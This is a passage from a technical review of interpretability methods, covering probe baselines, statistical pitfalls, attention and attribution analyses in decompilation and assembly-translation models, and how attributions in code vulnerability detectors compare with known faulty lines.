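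*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still gives selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. A good objection is that the network's states may help with the control task too, so control accuracy may not measure only what the probe can learn by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a language model by prompting it scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. High control accuracy is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the probe learned the task by itself.

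### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine one person sending the labels to another who already has the network's states. If the states are clearly related to the labels, the sender needs few bits.

In their online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue to the end:

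$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here x are the states, y the labels, θ_i the probe trained on the first t_i examples, and S the number of blocks. Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode. If the first 100 take 100 bits and the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, the other 900 take 0.32 bits each, for a total of about 390 bits. On a control task where the probability is 0.55, the total is about 876 bits.

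Accuracy can hide differences of this sort. In ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3 per cent) than on the real one (93.7 per cent), so selectivity would be negative. But the real labels took 173 kilobits to encode and the control labels took 302, because the probe needed more data to memorise arbitrary labels. In the next layer up, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second way of computing the code length, which includes the description of the probe itself, gave similar results. The code length also stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers have less need to search for a suitably small probe.

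### What the input already contains

A probe can pass both tests even if the network contributed nothing. For example, the text of a `cmp` instruction already shows that it compares two values, so a probe can recover this from any representation that preserves the text. Researchers can check for this by training one probe on the tokens alone and another on the states of an untrained network with the same architecture.

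*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much these baselines can change a result. The paper trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from the layers of BERT, then repeated this with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies.

For grammatical categories, only the middle layers stood out. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The raw embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers improved it slightly. The useful measure is therefore the gain over the untrained network.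 For code, a property that depends on distant instructions, such as which assignment supplied a variable's value, should be a more informative target than one that a single token reveals.

### Whether the network uses the property

A probe can beat every baseline even if the network does not use the property. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can remove the direction in the internal states that the probe relies on and check whether the output changes. For the loop probe, the researcher would check whether the decompiler stops writing `while` and `for` but still gets the arithmetic right. As a control, the researcher can remove a random direction of the same size.

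Adding the direction is weaker evidence because, as Madsen and colleagues caution, a direction can steer a model even if the model does not use it in its ordinary predictions. If removing the direction has no effect, the network may hold a copy of the information elsewhere, as in the example with nodes A and B.

### Dependent data and selected heads

All these tests can give false confidence if the researcher treats related instructions as independent. A dataset might have 10,000 instructions from 200 functions, but instructions from one function share a programmer, a compiler and a purpose, and the model tends to handle the whole function well or badly. With m instructions per function and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the instructions were independent. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the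 10,000 instructions give only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 times wider. Researchers usually correct for this by resampling whole functions, or whole projects if functions from one project resemble each other.

Duplicates cause a related error, because software projects copy code from one another. Tan and colleagues had to discard many near-duplicates from Decompile-Bench. If 30 per cent of the test functions have a copy in the training set, and a probe is 95 per cent accurate on those but 70 per cent on the rest, it will appear to be 77.5 per cent accurate. Splitting the data by project instead of by function avoids much of this. It doesn't remove code that two projects copied from a third, so the researcher should also search for duplicates. The test projects should be new to the code model as well as the probe, although this is hard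 to confirm when the developer has not published the training data.

Selecting the best of many attention heads also inflates results. The standard version of BERT has 144 heads, and many code models have the same design. If no head is related to the syntax tree, about 7 of the 144 will pass a test at the 0.05 level on average, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9 per cent if the heads are independent. If their agreement scores vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best will score about 0.58 by chance.

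*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, where some activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

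One correction divides the significance level by the number of heads. For 144 heads the threshold becomes 0.00035, so each head needs at least 2,879 scrambled maps. Choosing the head on one set of projects and measuring its agreement on another is simpler, and it also gives an estimate of the effect size that the selection doesn't inflate. Gema and colleagues similarly ranked heads on one set of questions and disabled them on another. The baseline should be selected in the same way as the head. *What Does BERT Look At?* compares the best head for each grammatical relation with the best fixed offset for that relation.

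The same applies to the choice of layer, attribution method, agreement score and treatment of line 0. A researcher who tries four attribution methods with three scores and two ways of handling signs has 24 results to choose from, even with one model.

| Test | Rival explanation it addresses | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Positional baseline and skill score | The attribution follows relative position | It follows another shallow rule, such as instruction type |
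| Circularly shifted maps | A cluster of high scores overlaps with the line by chance | The attribution follows position |
| Maps exchanged between functions of the same size | The attribution matches a typical layout | It follows instruction types |
| Randomised weights | The scores come from the input or the method | The scores depend on training but are unfaithful |
| Ablation with random and low-ranked controls | The highlighted parts do not affect the output | Redundant evidence hides an effect, or the input is unnatural |
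| Interventions covered by training | The output changed because the input was unfamiliar | A retrained model may differ from the original |
| Control tasks and description length | The probe learned the task itself | The input already contains the property |
| Token-identity and untrained-network baselines | Training added nothing to what the probe reads | The network does not use the property |
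| Removing the encoded property | The network does not use the property | Removal also damaged other information |
| Held-out projects without duplicates | The probe recognises copied code | The code model itself trained on the test projects |
| Resampling whole functions or projects | The result is within the true margin of error | The sample is unrepresentative |
| Separate data for confirmation | The best head or method won by luck | The result is specific to one model or compiler |

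## Attention and attribution in models that translate between source and machine code

Several papers on networks that process machine code use attention weights to explain what the network has learned, often showing the weights for only a few examples. *XDA* (Pei, Guan and colleagues, 2021) does this for disassembly, the task of recovering instructions and function boundaries from a program's raw bytes. *Semantics-Recovering Decompilation through Neural Machine Translation* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) does it for decompilation. Both papers report high accuracy, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence about how a model achieves it.

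### Chosen examples

Pei and colleagues first train XDA, a transformer, to predict hidden bytes of machine code from the rest. In one of their examples, the number is hidden in `sub rsp, 0x28`, an instruction that reserves 40 bytes of stack space at the start of a function. They say the model learns to search for the instruction that releases the space at the end, `add rsp, 0x28`, and to use the number there.

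In a second example, from the text editor Vim, Pei and colleagues hid the whole instruction that reserves stack space and gave the model no access to the one that releases it. The model still predicted all four bytes of the hidden instruction with high confidence. They conclude that it can deduce the space required from the body of the function. But the amount reserved was 40 bytes, which is very common on 64-bit Windows, for which this copy of Vim was compiled. Windows requires a function to reserve 32 bytes for any function it calls, and another 8 keep the stack aligned. A model that had only learned the most frequent value would also have been right.

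The second example also weakens the explanation of the first. If the model can predict the number without the releasing instruction, a large attention weight on that instruction does not show that the prediction depended on it. A direct test would change only the releasing instruction, to `add rsp, 0x38`. If the model takes the number from that instruction, it should then predict 0x38.

A third example is more convincing because the context points to a specific answer. Pei and colleagues hid `mov rdx, rdi`, one of the instructions that prepare the arguments of a function call. The instructions around it fill r9, r8 and ecx, which leaves rdx as the remaining argument register under the Windows calling convention. The model's two most likely values for the last byte both make rdx the destination, and together they have 93 per cent of the probability. Still, this is one call in one program.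 Hiding the same kind of instruction in thousands of calls, and comparing the model's predictions with guesses based on how often each register occurs, would show whether it has learned the convention.

SEAM, a decompiler by Liang and colleagues, splits assembly into pieces that each correspond to one line of C and translates them one at a time. The paper shows the attention weights for one example. When the model writes the variable `var0`, the highest weight is on the memory address 0x70, where the variable is stored. Liang and colleagues write that their results "sufficiently prove" that the model's understanding is reasonable and interpretable.

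The match is sensible, but it could easily be luck, because a short piece of assembly contains only a few addresses. Suppose there are three, and each attention head favours one of them at random whenever the model writes a variable. With four heads to choose from, the chance that at least one favours the correct address is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent.

Liang and colleagues could have checked every variable in their test programs against debug information, which is fairly reliable for unoptimised code. They had already used GCC's debug information to label 100,000 instructions for the network that splits the assembly. The line table alone would not help with this check, since every instruction in a piece should belong to the same line. The example also has little relevance to optimised programs. SEAM's accuracy was 92 per cent on a set of LeetCode solutions compiled without optimisation,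 but only about 20 per cent on 50 LeetCode solutions compiled at O1 to O3.

### Attention as an alignment between two assembly programs

Lee, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *Guess & Sketch*, used a language model's attention in a transpiler, a program that translates code between languages at a similar level. Theirs translates between the assembly languages of two processor families, ARMv8 and RISC-V. They trained the model on 307,916 pairs of assembly files, each pair compiled from the same C file. The model writes a translation, and a symbolic solver then tries to repair the doubtful parts. To repair a piece of the output, the solver needs to know which piece of the input it should match. It gets this from the model's attention, so mistakes in the attention can affect the repair.

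The procedure starts by averaging the attention weights at one layer. This gives a matrix W with a row for each output token and a column for each input token, and each row sums to 1. Both programs are divided into what Lee and colleagues call pure basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branches and no access to memory. These blocks are short in unoptimised code. In the price and tax example, the only one is the `add`. The system then aligns each output block b with the input block that receives the most attention from it:

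$$A(b) = \arg\max_{b'} \lVert W_{b,b'} \rVert$$

Here W with the subscripts b and b′ is the part of the matrix with the rows of output block b and the columns of input block b′. The formula does not specify the norm, and the choice can change which input block scores higher. Suppose an output block has two tokens, and each puts a weight of 0.07 on all eight tokens of one input block and 0.22 on both tokens of another. The eight-token block scores higher if the norm is the sum of the weights (1.12 to 0.88), but the two-token block scores higher if it is the square root of the summed squares (0.44 to 0.28).

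Next, the system flags likely mistakes: tokens the model gave a probability below 0.9 and references to items defined outside the block. It replaces the flagged tokens with holes, and the solver searches for values that make the output block compute the same result as the aligned input block. If the solver finds none, the system keeps the model's original text.

Lee and colleagues show one extracted alignment next to the true one, but in the main text they don't report accuracy over a set of programs. The evidence for the alignments is therefore mostly indirect and comes from how many translations the solver repaired. On 45 mathematical problems from Project Euler, translated in both directions, the language model alone translated 61 of 90 programs correctly, and the full system translated 70.

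Nearly all of this gain came from fixing faulty references to items elsewhere in the program, such as stored constants. These errors caused 11 translations to fail when the language model worked alone, but only one with the full system. The number of programs that failed because of errors in logic or memory handling did not change. In one example, the model referred to a stored constant but never created it. Its attention linked the reference to an ARM instruction containing the number 5.0, so the solver created a constant with that value.

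The repair worked because attention picked out an instruction with the right number. The nine additional correct programs are therefore reasonable evidence that attention contains some correct information about alignment. They are little help in estimating how often it is correct, because the system could try up to 100 candidate translations of each program and needed only one to succeed, so the alignment could be wrong in most candidates without affecting the result. When a program remained wrong, the alignment may have been wrong, or the solver may have been unable to handle the error. Lee and colleagues list both problems as limitations.

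They also did not compare attention with alignment by relative position. This omission matters because they compiled all the test programs at O0 (although the training data covered O0 to O3), and at that level a positional baseline might have found many of the same blocks.

Even a perfect alignment would not show that the model relied on the aligned block when it generated the output. The solver uses attention much as a researcher uses a probe. Testing reliance would require changing the 5.0 in the input and checking whether the model's own output changes with it.

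### Word alignment in natural-language translation

More precise figures exist for translation between human languages. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses attention to match each word it drafts to a source word, and it stops when that source word lies beyond the part of the transcript it treats as available.

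The translation model has 336 attention heads. Fuxa and Macháček scored each head by how often its highest weight within the source text fell on the correct source token, and kept the best eight for each language pair. For English to German, these eight heads together identified the correct source token for 90.4 per cent of 11,209 aligned tokens, compared with 68.5 per cent for all 336 heads. The results for Italian (91.9 against 67.4) and Chinese (93.5 against 65.8) were similar.

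The only reference alignments the paper describes come from GPT-5-mini, another language model, although the paper calls them "gold", a term that usually implies human annotators. The scores therefore measure agreement between neural networks. They may be too low where GPT-5-mini was wrong, or too high where both models made the same mistakes.

Selecting the best heads could also have inflated the scores, since the paper does not report whether different examples were used to choose the heads and to compare them. But luck in the selection could hardly explain a gap of 22 points, because with over 11,000 tokens the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points if the tokens are independent.

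This suggests that Lee and colleagues may have lost accuracy by averaging the attention at a layer, because a few heads can carry most of the alignment signal. The finding may not carry over, since their best model has separate attention from output to input, whereas Fuxa and Macháček use a model in which all the text shares one attention mechanism. In a diagnostic of this kind of model on 78 texts, 17 per cent of the attention from drafted words went to the source text and 81 per cent to other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far. A decompiler built on a general language model would probably behave similarly, so a low share of attention on the assembly would not necessarily mean poor alignment.

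Fuxa and Macháček also tested how much the better alignment helped the finished system. English-to-German translation quality was 0.879 with the eight heads and 0.885 with all of them (higher is better), but using all the heads made the system slower. A large difference in alignment accuracy therefore barely changed translation quality. This is another reason not to infer accurate alignments from the success of a system such as Guess & Sketch.

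The method of selecting heads should carry over to code if the researcher chooses the heads on some projects and tests them on others, but the accuracy figures probably will not. A word in one human language often corresponds to a single word in another, so it makes sense to check whether the highest weight is on the right word. A source line usually corresponds to several instructions, and tokens such as `eax` may occur dozens of times in one function, so a head that matches tokens by their content can put its weight in many wrong places. Some source tokens, such as a closing bracket, have no instruction of their own. However, a compiler's record is a better reference than another language model's output, at least at O0.

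Researchers who translate between high-level languages have no such record, and some also use a language model to match lines. In *A test-free semantic mistakes localization framework in Neural Code Translation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompt one to label each line of translated JavaScript with the corresponding line of Python. They use this mapping to compare small pieces of the two programs and find translation errors. The mapping could serve as a rough reference for checking attributions, with the same drawback as the word alignments from GPT-5-mini.

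### Corrupting the assembly input

*ASAP* tests reliance directly, without using attention weights. Its model receives each function as both pseudocode from the conventional decompiler Ghidra and a compressed form of the assembly. An encoder turns each chunk of up to 256 assembly tokens into one vector. Another component compresses these into 32 vectors, which the language model reads before the pseudocode.

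The researchers replaced the 32 vectors with zeros or with those of another randomly chosen function (which the paper calls shuffling), and left the pseudocode intact. In another test, they kept the assembly and masked about 10 per cent of the pseudocode tokens. They measured the re-execution rate, the percentage of generated functions that pass the original tests. The original functions came from C versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and were compiled with GCC.

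| Input | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assembly and pseudocode | 82.2 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 63.7 | 71.9 |
| Assembly replaced with zeros | 74.5 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Assembly from another function | 75.6 | 60.5 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 60.7 |
| Part of the pseudocode masked | 79.7 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 63.3 | 70.7 |

Both ways of corrupting the assembly lowered the rate at every optimisation level, so the model depends on its assembly input. Replacing the assembly with zeros lowered the rate by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Replacing it with assembly from another function lowered the rate by 6.6 points at O0 and by 11.7 to 13.8 points at the other levels, where it did more harm than zeros. Most of the output still compiled (91.5 per cent on average with another function's assembly, compared with 96.6 per cent normally), so the corruption mainly changed what the code did. The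 paper gives no margins of error, and some of the differences between levels may be noise.

As in other deletion tests, some of the loss could be due to the unusual input, but the zeros seem to do little harm of this kind. With them, the model still did slightly better at every level than LLM4Decompile-9B (average 62.0), the pseudocode-only model that the researchers started from. The comparison is imperfect because ASAP's model had additional training.

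The training also encourages this result. It penalises the model whenever the correct assembly does not improve its predictions by a set margin over zeros, so replacing the assembly with zeros should be expected to make the predictions somewhat worse. The training does not use assembly from another function in this way, so the result of that substitution is more informative.

The masking test does not show that the model relies more on assembly than on pseudocode, because the researchers removed all the correct assembly in one test but only about a tenth of the pseudocode in the other. The model had also been trained with up to that much masking. A fairer comparison would remove all of each input in turn, or replace the pseudocode with another function's, as they did with the assembly.

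None of this shows that the model uses the right instructions. It might take only general information from the assembly, such as the argument types or whether the function contains a loop, and the re-execution rate would still fall when that information was missing or wrong. The compression also makes individual instructions hard to examine, because the encoder averages all the tokens in a chunk into one vector. A function with 80 instructions of six tokens each would fill just two chunks.

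A narrower corruption would be more informative. *ASAP* describes a decompiler that wrongly infers an unsigned type, so its pseudocode fails on negative numbers even though the assembly shows that the comparison is signed. A researcher could take functions with this error and change only the conditional jump in the assembly, from the signed `jl` to the unsigned `jb`. If the model corrects the type with `jl` but not with `jb`, it must be using that instruction. Changing an unrelated jump would serve as a control.

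### A direct test against line tables

None of XDA, SEAM, Guess & Sketch and ASAP scores attributions against a compiler's line table at any optimisation level. Guess & Sketch has an alignment and ASAP has a test of reliance, but neither has both, which a single experiment could provide.

The experiment needs a decompiler that reads assembly as text, so that each instruction has its own tokens. The decompiler also should not have learned from line tables. This rules out ASAP, whose encoder was trained on source and assembly snippets that the researchers paired using debug information.

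For a function with 20 source lines, the researcher gives the model the assembly and the original source, with placeholders for the names, and records the probability of every source token. The researcher then corrupts the instructions that the table links to line 1, for example by substituting instructions of the same types from another function, and records the probabilities again. Doing this for every line takes 20 runs in addition to the first. The results form a 20 × 20 matrix E, in which E<sub>ℓk</sub> is how far the log-probability of source line ℓ falls when the instructions of line k are corrupted.

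An attribution method gives a second table of the same size, if the researcher adds up its scores for source line ℓ over the instructions linked to line k. Here is a constructed example with three lines:

| Source line | Fall from corrupting line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Attribution to line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
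| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The attribution agrees well with the line table for all three lines, with shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. It also agrees with what the model relied on for lines 1 and 3, but not for line 2. The model predicted line 2 mainly from the instructions of line 1, while the attribution method gave most of the credit to line 2's own instructions. A study that reported only the agreement score would count line 2 as a success.

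The model can be right to rely on another line's instructions, since line 2 may use a variable whose type is only clear from line 1. The researcher would have to separate such cases from shortcuts, perhaps with a program analysis that lists which lines depend on which. If all the falls in a row are small, the model may have guessed the line from the source text before it.

The researcher would then repeat the experiment at each optimisation level with both GCC and Clang, and compare the attribution scores with a positional baseline and with scores from a network with random weights. Beyond O0, errors in the line table would also affect E, since the researcher would sometimes corrupt the wrong instructions. Checking a sample by hand would help estimate how often this happens. Attention would be worth testing both as an average over a layer, as in Guess & Sketch, and in a few heads chosen on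 separate projects, as in the work on speech translation.

The number of functions need not be large. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC between an attribution method and the positional baseline, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across functions. About 71 independent functions would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 significance level. If the study takes ten functions from each project, with a correlation of 0.1 within projects, it needs about 134. A study at four levels with two compilers would need that many for each of the eight combinations, but it could use the same source functions for all of them.

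Computing E also takes only 21 runs of the model per function, whereas integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 1,000 gradient computations to explain the 20 lines. A reverse engineer might still use the attribution method because, without a line table, they don't know which instructions to corrupt together. Corrupting them one at a time can miss evidence that several instructions share.

Lee and colleagues' transpiler would be an even easier place to start, because they have published their models and training data. Compiling the same C file for both processors with debug information gives two line tables, M<sub>x</sub> for the input program and M<sub>y</sub> for the reference translation. An input instruction i and an output instruction j correspond if they share a source line, which is the case when

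$$\big(M_x^{\top} M_y\big)_{ij} > 0$$

This would replace the single alignment in their figure with an accuracy measured over thousands of functions. It would work best at O0, because errors in the two tables compound. If each table had the right line for 90 per cent of instructions and the errors were independent, both would be right for only 81 per cent of corresponding pairs.

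## Attribution in vulnerability detectors checked against known faulty lines

A vulnerability detector is a code model that reads a function and outputs the probability that it contains a security flaw. Several research groups have scored attributions for these models against an external reference, a list of lines that contain or might contain the flaw. None of the decompilation studies above scored attributions against an external reference. Agreement has mostly been low, which could mean that the attributions are poor or that they correctly describe a model that relies on something other than the flaw.

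### Where fault labels come from

Fix labels come from version history, which shows a function before and after programmers repaired a published vulnerability. A researcher can label as faulty the lines that the repair deleted or replaced. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, give an example from the download tool curl, where the repair replaced `len -= cut` with `len -= cut + 1`. They took such labels from Big-Vul, a dataset with over 10,000 vulnerable functions from real projects. They also labelled lines connected to the change by data or control dependencies, which helps when a repair only adds code, such as a missing check.

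The line that programmers repair is often not the line where the program goes wrong. These are four lines from a test program that Cheng and colleagues discuss:

```
3    data = new char[50];
6    char dest[100];
9    memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest)*sizeof(char));
10   dest[100-1] = '\0';
```

By line 9, `dest` contains 99 characters, so the program copies 99 bytes out of a 50-byte buffer. The error occurs on line 9, but the fix enlarges the buffer on line 3 and adjusts the two lines after it. An attribution that highlighted only line 9 would be quite a good explanation, but it would score zero against the fix label.

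Repairs also contain edits unrelated to the flaw, because programmers often tidy up other code in the same commit. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Croft and colleagues that found label error rates of 20 to 71 per cent in datasets from real projects. Some flaws are also impossible to recognise from the function alone. Whether a copy overflows, for example, may depend on a size that the caller passes in. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, cite a finding that most functions in the datasets examined lacked the context needed to judge them. Many detectors read only the first 510 tokens, so they may miss even a flaw that is visible in the function. Bian and colleagues found that in vulnerable functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79 per cent of repairs lay entirely beyond that point.

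Analysis labels come from a tool that examines code without running it. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) lists C operations that can cause a flaw, such as calls to `malloc`, `free` and `strcpy`, array indexing, pointer dereferences and most arithmetic, and uses a tool to mark every occurrence as a potentially vulnerable statement. The tool can easily label any function, but it marks an array access even if a bounds check makes it safe, and it misses a faulty call to a function that isn't on the list. In D2A, one of the paper's datasets, vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions have almost the same number of marked statements on average (111.1 and 111.4).

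For D2A, Steenhoek and colleagues also used a narrower reference, the sequence of statements that the analyser Infer reports as leading to a bug. No algorithm can find all such paths without error. Cheng and colleagues report that Croft's group judged over two-thirds of D2A's labels wrong, largely because of false alarms from Infer.

### Agreement with marked statements

Steenhoek and colleagues trained four transformers (CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5) to detect vulnerabilities on each of four datasets. They then applied plain gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and DeepLift, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. For a function with k marked tokens, they selected the k tokens with the highest attribution. If M is this selection and B the set of marked tokens, the agreement score is

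$$J = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}$$

Steenhoek and colleagues averaged J over the four methods. The medians for potentially vulnerable statements were between 10 and 20 per cent, and those for the Infer paths were 5 per cent or less. Attention weights also gave medians of 10 to 20 per cent for the marked statements, although a few heads reached 40 per cent on Big-Vul and 50 per cent on D2A. They concluded that the models often relied on spurious features.

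J is stricter than precision at k, so these scores look worse than they are. When M and B are the same size, precision at k equals 2J/(1 + J), so a J of 10 to 20 per cent means that 18 to 33 per cent of the selected tokens were marked. But a random selection would do equally well if 18 to 33 per cent of all tokens were marked, and the paper gives no random baseline. Vulnerable functions contain 86 to 146 potentially vulnerable statements on average, depending on the dataset, and the models take at most 512 tokens, so the attributions quite possibly agreed with the marks no better than chance.

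The paper also reports higher agreement on the datasets where the models had higher F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). F1 was 54 to 68 on D2A and Devign, and 39 to 43 on Big-Vul and ReVeal. However, about half the functions in D2A and Devign are vulnerable, compared with 6 and 10 per cent in the other two. If the test data had the same proportions, a rule that flagged every function would score about 70 on D2A and 63 on Devign, higher than any of the four models on the same dataset. The higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that the models detect vulnerabilities better there. Functions in D2A and Devign also have more marked statements on average (111 and 94, against 56 and 33), which could raise agreement by chance.

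Steenhoek and colleagues then gave the models the marked statements directly. Copying up to 100 tokens of these statements to the start of the input and retraining raised F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain, from 57.19 to 66.76 for UniXcoder on D2A, still left the model below the rule that flags everything. Putting special tokens around each marked token helped in only 7 combinations, and CodeT5's score on Devign fell from 58.79 to 4.67, perhaps because the extra tokens pushed real code out of the limited input.

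Copying the statements raised average agreement by 36 to 111 per cent for the attribution methods and by 51 to 232 per cent for attention. The paper calls this strong evidence that the models learned to use the marked statements. But the researchers counted the copied tokens as marked, which also raises the agreement expected by chance. For example, if 100 of 400 tokens are marked, copying them all makes it 200 of 500. The expected J for a random selection then rises from about 14 to 25 per cent, a 75 per cent increase with no change in the model. The largest increases are probably too big to explain this way. Still, CodeBERT's agreement rose on every dataset while its F1 fell on two of the four, and agreement with the Infer paths fell.

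### Fidelity and coverage

Cheng and colleagues included a random baseline in their study of seven detectors, all built before large language models became common. Four were graph neural networks, which read a program as statements linked by dependencies, and three were recurrent networks, which read it token by token. The researchers applied five explanation methods to the graph networks and five others to the recurrent networks. They explained only vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly flagged.

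They measured fidelity, the average fall in the predicted probability after altering the k highest-scoring tokens or statements. They also measured coverage, the share of the labelled tokens or statements that appeared among those k. They calculated coverage separately for lines that trigger the flaw and lines that the repair changed. The table shows their results with k = 7 for SySeVR, a recurrent detector, on SARD, a large collection of test programs. The ceiling is what coverage would be if all seven tokens came from repaired lines.

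| Method | Fidelity | Coverage of repaired lines |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.86 |

LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour on altered copies of the input, had the highest fidelity of the five methods, but its coverage was close to random. DeepLift had the lowest fidelity and the highest coverage. Results on real code were no better. For TokenLSTM on Big-Vul, the best method covered 9 per cent of the labelled tokens, compared with 5 per cent for random tokens and a possible maximum of 30 per cent. Several methods for graph networks did worse than random.

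Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate explanations of vulnerability detectors, and that it is unsuitable for doing so. This seems right if the explanations are meant to show a programmer where the flaw is. It is less convincing for judging whether they are faithful to the model, because fidelity is the only one of these scores that depends on the model's response. Altering the seven tokens LIME selected removed most of SySeVR's confidence, while altering random tokens hardly affected it. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar input, but the simplest interpretation is that LIME found tokens SySeVR relied on, few of which were on the repaired lines.

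Cheng and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that the detectors were partly to blame. They masked 100 random sets of one to three tokens or statements in each function. Depending on the detector, 43 to 90 per cent of the masks that changed its verdict touched no labelled line. But most code is unlabelled, so many masks would miss the labelled lines by chance. If nine-tenths of a function is unlabelled, about 81 per cent of such masks will miss them, so a figure near 80 per cent suggests that the labelled lines mattered no more than the rest.

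In a more informative experiment, they retrained four detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with equal numbers of lines, so that the models had fewer superficial differences to learn, and compared explanations before and after retraining for three of them. For the graph network Reveal, the top-seven coverage of repaired lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68 with GradCAM and from 0.73 to 0.80 with DeepLift. For TokenLSTM, it rose from 0.21 to 0.34 with SHAP. Coverage did not always rise, and with DeepLift on the detector IVDetect it fell from 0.70 to 0.58. The explanation methods did not change, so at least part of the earlier disagreement must have come from the models. *VISION* (2025) describes a similar remedy, training graph networks on minimally changed functions with the opposite label, and reports that explanations then tend to favour relevant code.

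Later work extended the comparison to transformers and newer attribution methods. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) used attention, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through a transformer by fixed rules. Their score gives each line a relevance between 0 and 1 instead of selecting a fixed number of tokens. They found that lines without the flaw consistently influenced the predictions. In their opening example, a CodeBERT detector correctly flags a function whose flaw is on line 4, but the attribution highlights lines 3 and 5. Those lines might contain context that the model needs to judge line 4, so even this example does not necessarily show that the model relies on a shortcut.

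### Telling a shortcut from a poor explanation

Researchers can often tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong by masking the highlighted lines and the faulty lines separately and comparing the resulting changes in the predicted probability.

| Masking the highlighted lines | Masking the faulty lines | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Little change | The explanation is right and the model uses a shortcut |
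| Little change | Large fall | The model uses the faulty lines and the explanation missed them |
| Large fall | Large fall | The model uses both and the explanation is incomplete |
| Little change | Little change | The evidence is redundant or spread over the whole function |

Random lines of similar length again serve as the control.

In *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) give an example where the explanation seems to be at fault. They look for the smallest part of a program that is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. Their example model predicts the name `addItem` for a method that adds an item to a list and then logs the text "Add item". The logging statement alone is sufficient to produce the right name, but it isn't necessary, because removing it hardly changes the prediction. The expression that adds the item is both sufficient and necessary, yet it contains none of the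 five tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest. They also retrained their models on reduced programs, so that such inputs would be familiar, and almost always found the same essential code.

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) tests the detector without any attribution method. It keeps deleting code from a correctly flagged function while the model still predicts "vulnerable", then checks whether the flaw is still there. If a detector flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions and the flaw survives in 48 of the reduced versions, its ordinary recall is 0.80 but its signal-aware recall is 0.48. In the other 32 cases, the model still predicted "vulnerable" for code that no longer contained the flaw.

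Removing a faulty line is an imperfect test because it removes both the flaw and the text around it. Without line 9, the test program above is safe, so a good detector should lower the probability it assigns to a vulnerability. A detector that only reacts to the word `memmove` would do the same. Repairing the fault distinguishes the two detectors because the repaired program still calls `memmove`.

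Cheng and colleagues tried this with 100 correctly flagged functions from each group of SARD programs. They repaired the functions by hand, differently from the dataset's repairs. In the example, they either reduced `dest` to 50 bytes or copied only 50 bytes. The detectors classified 10 to 32 per cent of the hand-repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the dataset's own repairs. This suggests that the detectors had learned what the usual repair looks like rather than what makes a program safe.

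In the printed example, however, the version with the smaller `dest` is still vulnerable because it keeps line 10, which writes to position 99 of an array that now has only 50 positions. A detector would be right to flag it. This may be an error in the figure, but a study of this kind should run its repaired programs under a memory checker before counting alarms as mistakes.

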